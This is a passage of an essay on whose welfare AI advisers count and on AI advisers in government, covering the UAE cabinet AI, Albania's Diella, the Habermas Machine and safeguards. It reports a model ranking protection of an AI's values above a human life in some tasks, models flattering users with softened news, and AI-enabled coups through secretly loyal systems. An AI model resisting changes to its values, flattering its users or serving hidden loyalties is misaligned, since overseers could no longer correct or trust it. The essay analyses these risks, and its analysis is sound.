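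Researchers have tried to measure how much language models value the lives of people in different countries. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred from their choices how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. These estimates depend partly on the method's assumption that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, so that going from 10 to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10.

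They also depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models similar choices, either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of values was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the implied price of a human life nearly doubled. The models also ranked outcomes that saved or lengthened lives in seven world regions. Qwen's ranking changed a great deal between tasks (a correlation of 0.42 at worst), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed (0.96).

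Foreigners can also be the people receiving the advice. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user should accept sums from $1 to $25 for a one-hour delay to an appointment. It varied only the user's country, across 193 countries. On average, the models priced the delay at $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. All five set the highest price for Europe, and four set the lowest for Africa. GLM-5.2's average prices were $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa.

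For two of the models, differences in average income explained over 80 per cent of the variation between countries. A dollar is worth more to someone who earns less, so a lower price doesn't prove that a model gives less weight to Africans' welfare. But a user whose assistant settles for $1.10 may get less money than she could have. An adviser that added up such prices to decide where to reduce waiting times would also favour the rich, which is the opposite of what the square-root rule does. The results also varied with wording, and under one version of the question Mistral Large 3 set the price at $25 for everyone.

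### People not yet born

The argument for counting later people fully is that when someone is born seems no more relevant to their importance than where they are born. Even a small annual discount produces strange results over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, welfare 70 years from now counts half as much as welfare today, and one death today counts as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now.

Uncertainty is a better reason than impatience to give the future less weight. Forecasts become less reliable further ahead, and the people in question may never exist. If humanity had a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, it would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving for 500 years. An adviser could multiply gains 500 years away by 0.61 without treating the people alive then as less important. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reviews evidence that people also discount the future out of impatience,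 though many care about their descendants. That impatience concerns their own pleasures, so it is a weak reason to discount other people's lives.

The strongest argument against counting later people equally is that there may be so many of them. If a trillion people live in the future, raising each person's welfare by a thousandth of a unit adds up to a billion units, 100,000 times as much as programme A achieves. Strong longtermists accept that effects on the far future should usually dominate our decisions. *Eigenism* (2026) argues instead that our duties to people depend on how closely we are connected to them, so we owe a great deal to our grandchildren and much less to strangers in the deep future. On this view, people alive today do not have to sacrifice everything for their successors, but our duties to living strangers who have little in common with us would also seem to be weaker.

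Current evidence on models concerns patience more than fairness between generations. A model that tells a client to save for retirement may still ignore people who will be born after she dies. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that a small Qwen model discounted the future several times less steeply than people do, but not consistently across contexts. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), older models favoured long-term over short-term interests in about 84 per cent of dilemmas.

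### Animals

Peter Singer argues that animals count because suffering matters whoever suffers. Tom Regan argues that they count because many of them are "subjects of a life", with experiences and interests of their own. Some people would exclude animals, or count them much less, because animals can't take on duties or agree to rules. Others would do so because they hold that human relationships create special obligations. The problem with the first reason is that it also applies to infants, who can't take on duties either.

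Suppose a fourth programme, D, would move 50,000 hens out of cages and raise the welfare of each by 3 units on the human scale. If hens' welfare counts fully, the gain is 150,000 units, and D beats A as long as hens' welfare counts for more than about 7 per cent as much as people's. An adviser has to separate the moral question of whether a unit of welfare matters less because a hen has it from the partly factual question of how much a hen's life improves. Nobody has a reliable way to compare that improvement with a human gain.

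*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reports that the public, professionals and policymakers generally want to reduce the suffering of animals that may be sentient, but would give them much less protection than they would give humans. In the Los Angeles Times article *The real AI nightmare*, Brian Kateman, who campaigns to reduce the consumption of animal products, argues that an AI system that does exactly what people want would make factory farming more efficient. He wants "sentient alignment", in which AI serves every being that can feel pleasure or pain, and accepts that this might mean banning animal testing or closing zoos against most people's wishes. An AI adviser could take animals' welfare into account without imposing such measures, because its client would still decide.

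Models can usually tell when a statement favours humans over animals, but they often don't object to it. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), 17 models recognized such statements with 86 per cent accuracy on average, but even the best model scored only 53.1 per cent for judging them morally wrong. The second score measures agreement with a moral view that many people reject, so a low score isn't necessarily a mistake. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that such tests score only what models write, not whether any concern for animals affects what they do when they can make bookings or purchases.

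Trhlik and colleagues found that the ranking of animals also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked saving 100 dogs, bees, elephants and other animals in different tasks, and the correlation between its two most different rankings was 0.70.

### Digital minds

Whether an AI system could itself have welfare depends heavily on what welfare is. A system needs conscious experience if welfare is pleasure, but may not need it if welfare is the satisfaction of desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents (language models with added abilities to observe, remember and plan) have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), however, holds that current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy them in some way that isn't obvious.

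Tests are unlikely to settle soon whether AI systems have moral standing. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), every established criterion for moral standing requires access to a being's inner states. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to write from people who describe theirs. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that people routinely leave AI systems outside the "moral circle" of beings whose interests matter, though they express some concern for these systems. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) summarizes US surveys from 2021 to 2023 in which 20 per cent of people thought some AI systems were already sentient, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69 per cent supported banning its development.

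*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that treating an unfeeling system as a person can lead to emotional dependence and manipulation, while ignoring a system that does feel would be a moral error on a large scale. It cites Jonathan Birch's proposal that precautions be proportionate to the probability of sentience. Anthropic has taken one small precaution by allowing some models to end persistently abusive conversations. The company says publicly that it is uncertain whether Claude has wellbeing, a stance that Fortune (2026) describes as setting it apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

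Because a model can be copied many times, even a small chance that its copies would be harmed can produce a large expected loss. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a million running copies would each lose 2 units, the expected loss would be 20,000, twice what programme A gains. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked only about minds with at least roughly a human capacity for welfare, partly to avoid disputes over huge populations with very little welfare each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports some protections for digital people but warns that certain rights could make it easier for them to take power from humans.

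An AI adviser also has a conflict of interest here, or may act as if it had one. Trhlik and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. The choices were hypothetical, but they are a reason to get a second opinion before relying on a model's advice about how to treat models.

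### Proposals for settling who counts

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a very powerful AI would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had developed further together. The AI would act where people's improved wishes agreed. This would avoid locking in today's prejudices and leave the choice of welfare function to wiser versions of ourselves.

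The proposal assumes that those wiser versions would agree enough to be useful. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and discover they share one extrapolated volition. It rejects the idea that humanity has such a hidden common goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. Anderson and colleagues add that an AI following extrapolated wishes might deceive people if it concluded that, on reflection, they would approve of kind lies. They would make honesty and accuracy minimum requirements that no extrapolation can override.

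Someone also has to choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Starting with all living humans leaves out animals and later generations. If people would care about hens on reflection, their extrapolated wishes would protect hens, but only as much as people turned out to care. Tenants would be in a similar position if their landlord's concern for them were their only protection. Extrapolating the hens' own wishes isn't obviously better, because it is unclear what a hen would want if it knew more and thought faster.

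The computer scientist Stuart Russell called for AI that is "provably beneficial to humans" in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* describes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from people's behaviour. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting, which would help to keep it an adviser. But people who haven't been born have no behaviour to learn from, and animals count only through human preferences. The machine also needs a way to weigh people's preferences when they conflict, and observing behaviour doesn't show how much weight each person's should get.

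Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than try to find the true morality. One method he considered comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 2,000 living people in the budget example can expect to gain 5 units from A and 3 from B. She might choose A for that reason, or B to protect herself in case she turns out to be poor. C becomes attractive only if she might also be one of the people who will live later. The veil makes her choice impartial only among the people she might be, and whoever uses the method must first decide who to include.

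### Advice under moral uncertainty

An adviser that isn't sure which moral view is right could follow the one it considers most likely. Suppose it adds up gains, and is 60 per cent confident that later people count fully and 40 per cent confident that they don't count at all. Following the likelier view, it recommends C. If it instead multiplies C's 15,000 units by 0.6, it gets 9,000, which is less than A's 10,000, so it recommends A. Multiplying takes account of how much is at stake if the adviser is wrong, but it also lets a tiny probability of an enormous population determine the recommendation, as with the million copies.

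This calculation works because both views measure gains in the same units. An adviser unsure whether to add welfare or add square roots has no common unit for comparing 10,000 on one scale with 627 on the other. It could rescale each view so that the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0. If it considers the two rules equally likely and compares only A and B, each programme averages 50. Adding C, with later people counted at half, raises A to about 60 and leaves B at 50. C breaks the tie even though neither rule would choose it, just as an extra option can change the winner of a Borda count.

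Moral uncertainty is most useful as a reason to look for options that do well under several moral theories. If the official could split the money, or run programme B in a way that also helped later residents, she might not need to decide which theory is right.

### Impartial advice or declared weights

An adviser that was always as impartial as Firth's ideal observer would be strange to consult. It might tell a mother who asked how to spend her savings on her daughter's education that strangers need the money more. Most people think she may favour her daughter, within limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the people on whose behalf Claude acts from those whose interests Claude should merely take into account. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but respects the safety codes that protect others. Its list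 of harms to avoid includes harms to "non-human beings", and its list of values to weigh includes the welfare of all sentient beings. The values are in no particular order, so the document gives no rule for weighing a farmer's profit against the welfare of hens.

I think an adviser should uphold a minimum level of protection for everyone it might help to harm, let the client decide how to weigh people's welfare beyond that, and state whose welfare it has counted. It could tell the official that it added up the gains to current residents and that this favours A. It could add that B is better if she gives priority to the poor, and that C is better if she gives later residents more than two thirds of the weight she gives current ones. She could then see which moral judgement her decision depends on.

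Such a statement has to describe what the adviser did. Since a model's implied weights change with the task, the adviser might claim to have counted everyone equally when its recommendation depended on something else. It is safer for the official to choose the weights first and the adviser to calculate from them, as in Giubilini and Savulescu's design. This takes longer, and many everyday requests don't justify the extra time. The adviser's suggested weights would also influence her, because many people accept a default.

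Stating the scope of advice does not directly help affected parties who never see the statement. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. If 1,000 farmers ask how to fit more hens into a shed, Claude's decision about whether to mention the hens' welfare affects every shed.

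## AI advice to governments and to the public as a whole

Advice to a government minister can affect millions of people, whom the minister is supposed to serve. Suppose a health minister has money for ten clinics. Building them where people are sickest would prevent 900 early deaths over a decade, while building them in districts her party might lose at the next election would prevent 600. An adviser loyal to the minister's career would recommend the second plan, even though 300 more people would die early.

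British ministers have special advisers, who help them with party politics, and civil servants, who must be impartial. An AI adviser that taxpayers fund should be impartial too, but it should still accept goals that voters have endorsed. If a government won an election by promising tax cuts, the adviser can compare ways of cutting taxes and point out who would lose from each, without questioning whether to cut them.

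### AI advisers in cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, it would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, analyse decisions as they were made and give technical advice. Sheikh Mohammed did not say whether the system would have a vote, who would build it or whether the public would see its advice.

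In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor", Dubai Media Office reported. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes it as 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, review what other countries do and make recommendations. They also check whether officials carry out the cabinet's decisions. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a separate system for issuing decisions with help from the adviser and AI agents, to keep work going and speed up decisions.

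The system for issuing decisions would go beyond advice if its decisions took effect unless a minister objected. Official statements differ on how much AI should decide. In January the cabinet's secretary-general said that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). In April the government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026) gives the aim as "more autonomous execution and decision-making". In November the government unveiled another platform, FedAI, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

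The cabinet also oversees AI through a new authority for AI and data that will report directly to it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. Voters can't dismiss the ministers, because the rulers of the seven emirates hold power by inheritance and the partly elected national council only advises. All of this describes what the government intends the adviser to do and isn't evidence that the cabinet now makes better decisions.

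Albania's AI system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it a minister that September, after a presidential decree authorized him to create a virtual ministry. Rama said it would help make public tenders entirely free of corruption. In practice, it helped people apply for documents and appointments online, which removes some chances for officials to demand bribes. Its next task was to summarize bids for government contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified, according to Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, an Albanian translation of a New York Times report. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that this role was still in development a year after the appointment.

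The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs it on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But the case shows why an AI that gives honest advice would not be enough. In *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of the journalists' investigation behind these reports, digital government specialist Erjon Curraj says that what matters most is who controls the data and guarantees its integrity.

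Rama now describes Diella more modestly. In a September 2026 speech to the United Nations, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. According to ABC Color, nobody has been named as legally responsible for Diella.

Most official use of AI happens out of public view. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often asked ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year the magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. A British trial gave 20,000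 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The business department's own evaluation found no firm evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Neither result shows whether ministers received better advice.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also advise a group of citizens about what they might agree on. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from free and equal discussion.

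A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately writes an opinion. A language model then drafts a set of statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using an election method that picks the draft that would beat every other one head to head, if there is one. The participants read the winning draft and write criticisms. The language model uses these to write new drafts, and the system chooses among them in the same way.

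The system holds a simulated election among the drafts using the group members' predicted votes, and the members judge only the result. This lets the system consider many more drafts than anyone would want to read. But it may poorly predict the votes of someone with unusual views, who may then never see the draft she would have liked best.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. When participants compared the AI mediator's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The final statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while still reflecting the majority's view. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison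 doesn't show that the AI can match a trained facilitator. The AI mediator used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and current models could probably write better drafts.

Some of the same researchers had earlier run an experiment in which they secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a group's statement (Bakker et al., 2022). Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, which suggests, reassuringly, that the statements reflect what people write. But an operator could use the same method to exclude a troublesome group, and the others would see only a fluent statement that they agreed with.

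Later projects have used similar methods outside the laboratory. Konya and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza, using language models and repeated rounds of voting. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of participants on each side supported. The participants already worked for peace, so the result is weak evidence of what other Israelis and Palestinians would support. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents submitted and voted on ideas for the area's future in 2025, and Google's software summarized the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had overwhelming support, but the residents had chosen to take part and did not have to give anything up to support an idea.

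Many people may not want to take part in a public discussion if AI runs it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) randomly assigned 1,850 people in Germany to read about either AI-led or human-led deliberation. Those who read about the AI version were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. Reluctance was greatest among people who saw AI as risky, so an AI-led assembly on AI regulation could leave out many of those most worried about AI.

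Some critics doubt that the Habermas Machine supports deliberation. Participants write to the machine and never speak to each other, so nobody has to answer another person's argument. For Habermas, what matters is that good reasons persuade people, but a statement can win votes by being vague. Everyone in a town might endorse "we need affordable homes that respect the character of the area", and the council would still not know whether to approve a ten-storey block. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) see such tools as a way to find possible agreement, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions politicians have already taken.

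### What better advice could do for a public

Governments make many decisions without looking at all the relevant evidence, because nobody has time. A minister may get two pages on a new road when the effects on housing, air quality and bus routes would fill a book. An expert quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) makes the same point about transport policy and expects AI to trace such links across departments. The gain could be greatest for small or poor countries, which have few analysts and often rely on foreign consultants.

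AI could also let officials consider the views of far more people. A public consultation can attract thousands of written replies, and officials may tire and read the later ones less carefully. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. If reading replies takes much less work, governments can consult more often and accept replies in more languages.

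Language models can help governments read large numbers of public comments, but they also make it easier to fake public consultation. An organized campaign can use a model to write 10,000 different letters, and a government can use one to predict what citizens would say instead of asking them. Because models imitate social groups poorly, these predictions would probably be least accurate for the people officials know least about.

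AI advisers might also give leaders bad news that officials are afraid to deliver, such as a forecast of a poor harvest. But a leader who punishes honest officials is unlikely to have an honest AI adviser for long. The people who configure the system could lose their jobs over what it reports, and a model trained to please its users may soften bad news even if nobody tells it to.

### Power over the adviser

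Someone who controls a government's adviser can influence its decisions without holding any office. For example, Diella might one day assess two bids, each scored out of 100 for price and for experience. The first scores 90 for price and 50 for experience, and the second scores 60 and 90. If price gets 60 per cent of the weight and experience gets the rest, the first bid wins by 74 to 72. If price gets 55 per cent, the second wins by 73.5 to 72. An official who could quietly change the weight by five points could decide the contract without bribing anyone who reads the bids, and the summary would still look impartial.

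*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could seize power with AI systems that are loyal to one leader, that have secret loyalties, or that nobody else can use. Human officials limit a leader partly because they can object, resign or tell a newspaper. If a president plans to postpone an election illegally, the lawyers and planners who help him will know about it. A president who can get the same help from a private AI adviser needs fewer accomplices. An adviser that refused to help with such plans would restore some of this protection, but only if the president couldn't have it retrained.

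The developer of a widely used model has influence over both the government and the public, because the same model may advise a minister on a bill and millions of voters on how to judge it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of one persuasive conversation had mostly faded months later, so a slight bias in the model's answers about a bill could matter most in the week of a vote.

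Many governments may come to depend on the same few companies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for one dollar. Such offers help agencies that could not otherwise afford good tools, but switching becomes harder once staff have built their work around one model. A country that relies on a foreign company could lose access to its AI adviser in a dispute with that company's home government.

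Governments that rely on the same model will also make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 governments are drafting a banking rule, and each one's adviser has a 10 per cent chance of missing the same serious flaw. On average, two of the 20 will adopt the flawed rule, whether or not they all use the same model. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more will adopt it is only about one in 140,000. If all 20 rely on one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them will adopt it. No country will then have a sound rule for the others to copy when the flaw appears.

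### Estlund's objection to rule by experts

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how a country should be run, but he denies that this gives them a right to run it. He replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should exercise more, but she has no authority to make him do it.

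Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people can dispute any list of who the experts are. Suppose a country gave extra votes to university graduates. They might know more economics, but they might also share a bias that nobody has yet identified, and its harm could outweigh the benefit of their knowledge. Someone without a degree can reasonably object on these grounds without being able to name the bias.

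This doesn't rule out expert advice. A minister who listens to an adviser and rejects its recommendation is not ruled by the adviser, just as a patient is not ruled by her doctor. Estlund also thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would. Advice that helps an elected government avoid mistakes could therefore strengthen the government's claim to be obeyed.

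The objection does apply when ministers approve whatever the system recommends and so decide in name only, or when they offer the advice itself as the justification. If a minister closes a town's hospital because "the system found this would save the most lives", a resident can reasonably doubt that the system is an expert on what the country owes a remote town. If she instead cites survival rates, travel times and staff shortages, and explains why she gives them more weight than the town's attachment to its hospital, the resident can dispute her reasons. A recommendation can prompt a decision, but the minister has to justify it with reasons she herself can defend.

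A language model can supply such reasons on request, whether or not they influenced its recommendation. John Danaher, who extended Estlund's argument to algorithms in 2016, worried that people would find the systems behind public decisions too opaque to understand or contest. Fluent explanations could make this worse by hiding the opacity. The suspicion of unidentified bias is also stronger for models than for graduates, since researchers have already found cultural leanings in the models' advice.

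A government can reduce the problem by separating forecasts from value judgements. If an AI adviser has predicted hospital waiting times accurately for five years, the opposition can check those forecasts against the actual times, but no record could show that the adviser gives the right weight to the interests of a remote town. Ministers should therefore decide themselves how much weight to give different interests, and announce what they decide.

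### Safeguards

Publishing officials' questions along with the answers would let outsiders see how ministers use the adviser. In the ten clinics case, the record would show whether the minister asked where people were sickest or which districts her party might lose. The record would also have to include the system's standing instructions and the documents it searched, because these shape the answers too. Governments usually keep cabinet advice secret so that officials can speak frankly. A machine doesn't need this protection, but ministers need room to explore bad ideas, and if every question became public at once, many would use a private account on their own phones. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the record after the decision, with an independent inspector for national security matters.

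Using AI models from competing developers protects a government against a fault or hidden loyalty in one company's model. A finance ministry could put the same question to two developers' models and have each criticize the other's answer. This offers less protection than it seems to if both models learned from much the same text, and it doesn't help if the minister asks them the wrong question.

That problem is easier to solve if parliament can use the same system with the same data. An opposition member could repeat the minister's question about the clinics, tell the system to give no weight to marginal districts, and ask the minister in public why the answer changed. Small parties would gain most, because they have few researchers. Albania's plan is closer to the reverse. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 AI assistants connected to Diella, one for each of his own party's members of parliament.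 Equal access would not help much where parliament is too weak to make ministers answer, as in the Emirates. It would also leave everyone exposed to any faults in the shared model.

Public ownership would reduce dependence on companies. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. A government can run such a model on its own machines, and no company can withdraw or change it. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so a government that used it for everything would lose some of the benefit of AI advice. Britain has taken a middle course, building tools such as Consult itself but running them on companies' models.

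Public ownership does not protect people from their own government, as Albania's AKSHI, a public agency, shows. A national statistics office is a better example. The government pays for it, but in many countries ministers are not allowed to alter its figures or delay them until after an election. An AI adviser could have a similar status, with a board appointed by parliament and any change to its instructions published before it takes effect.
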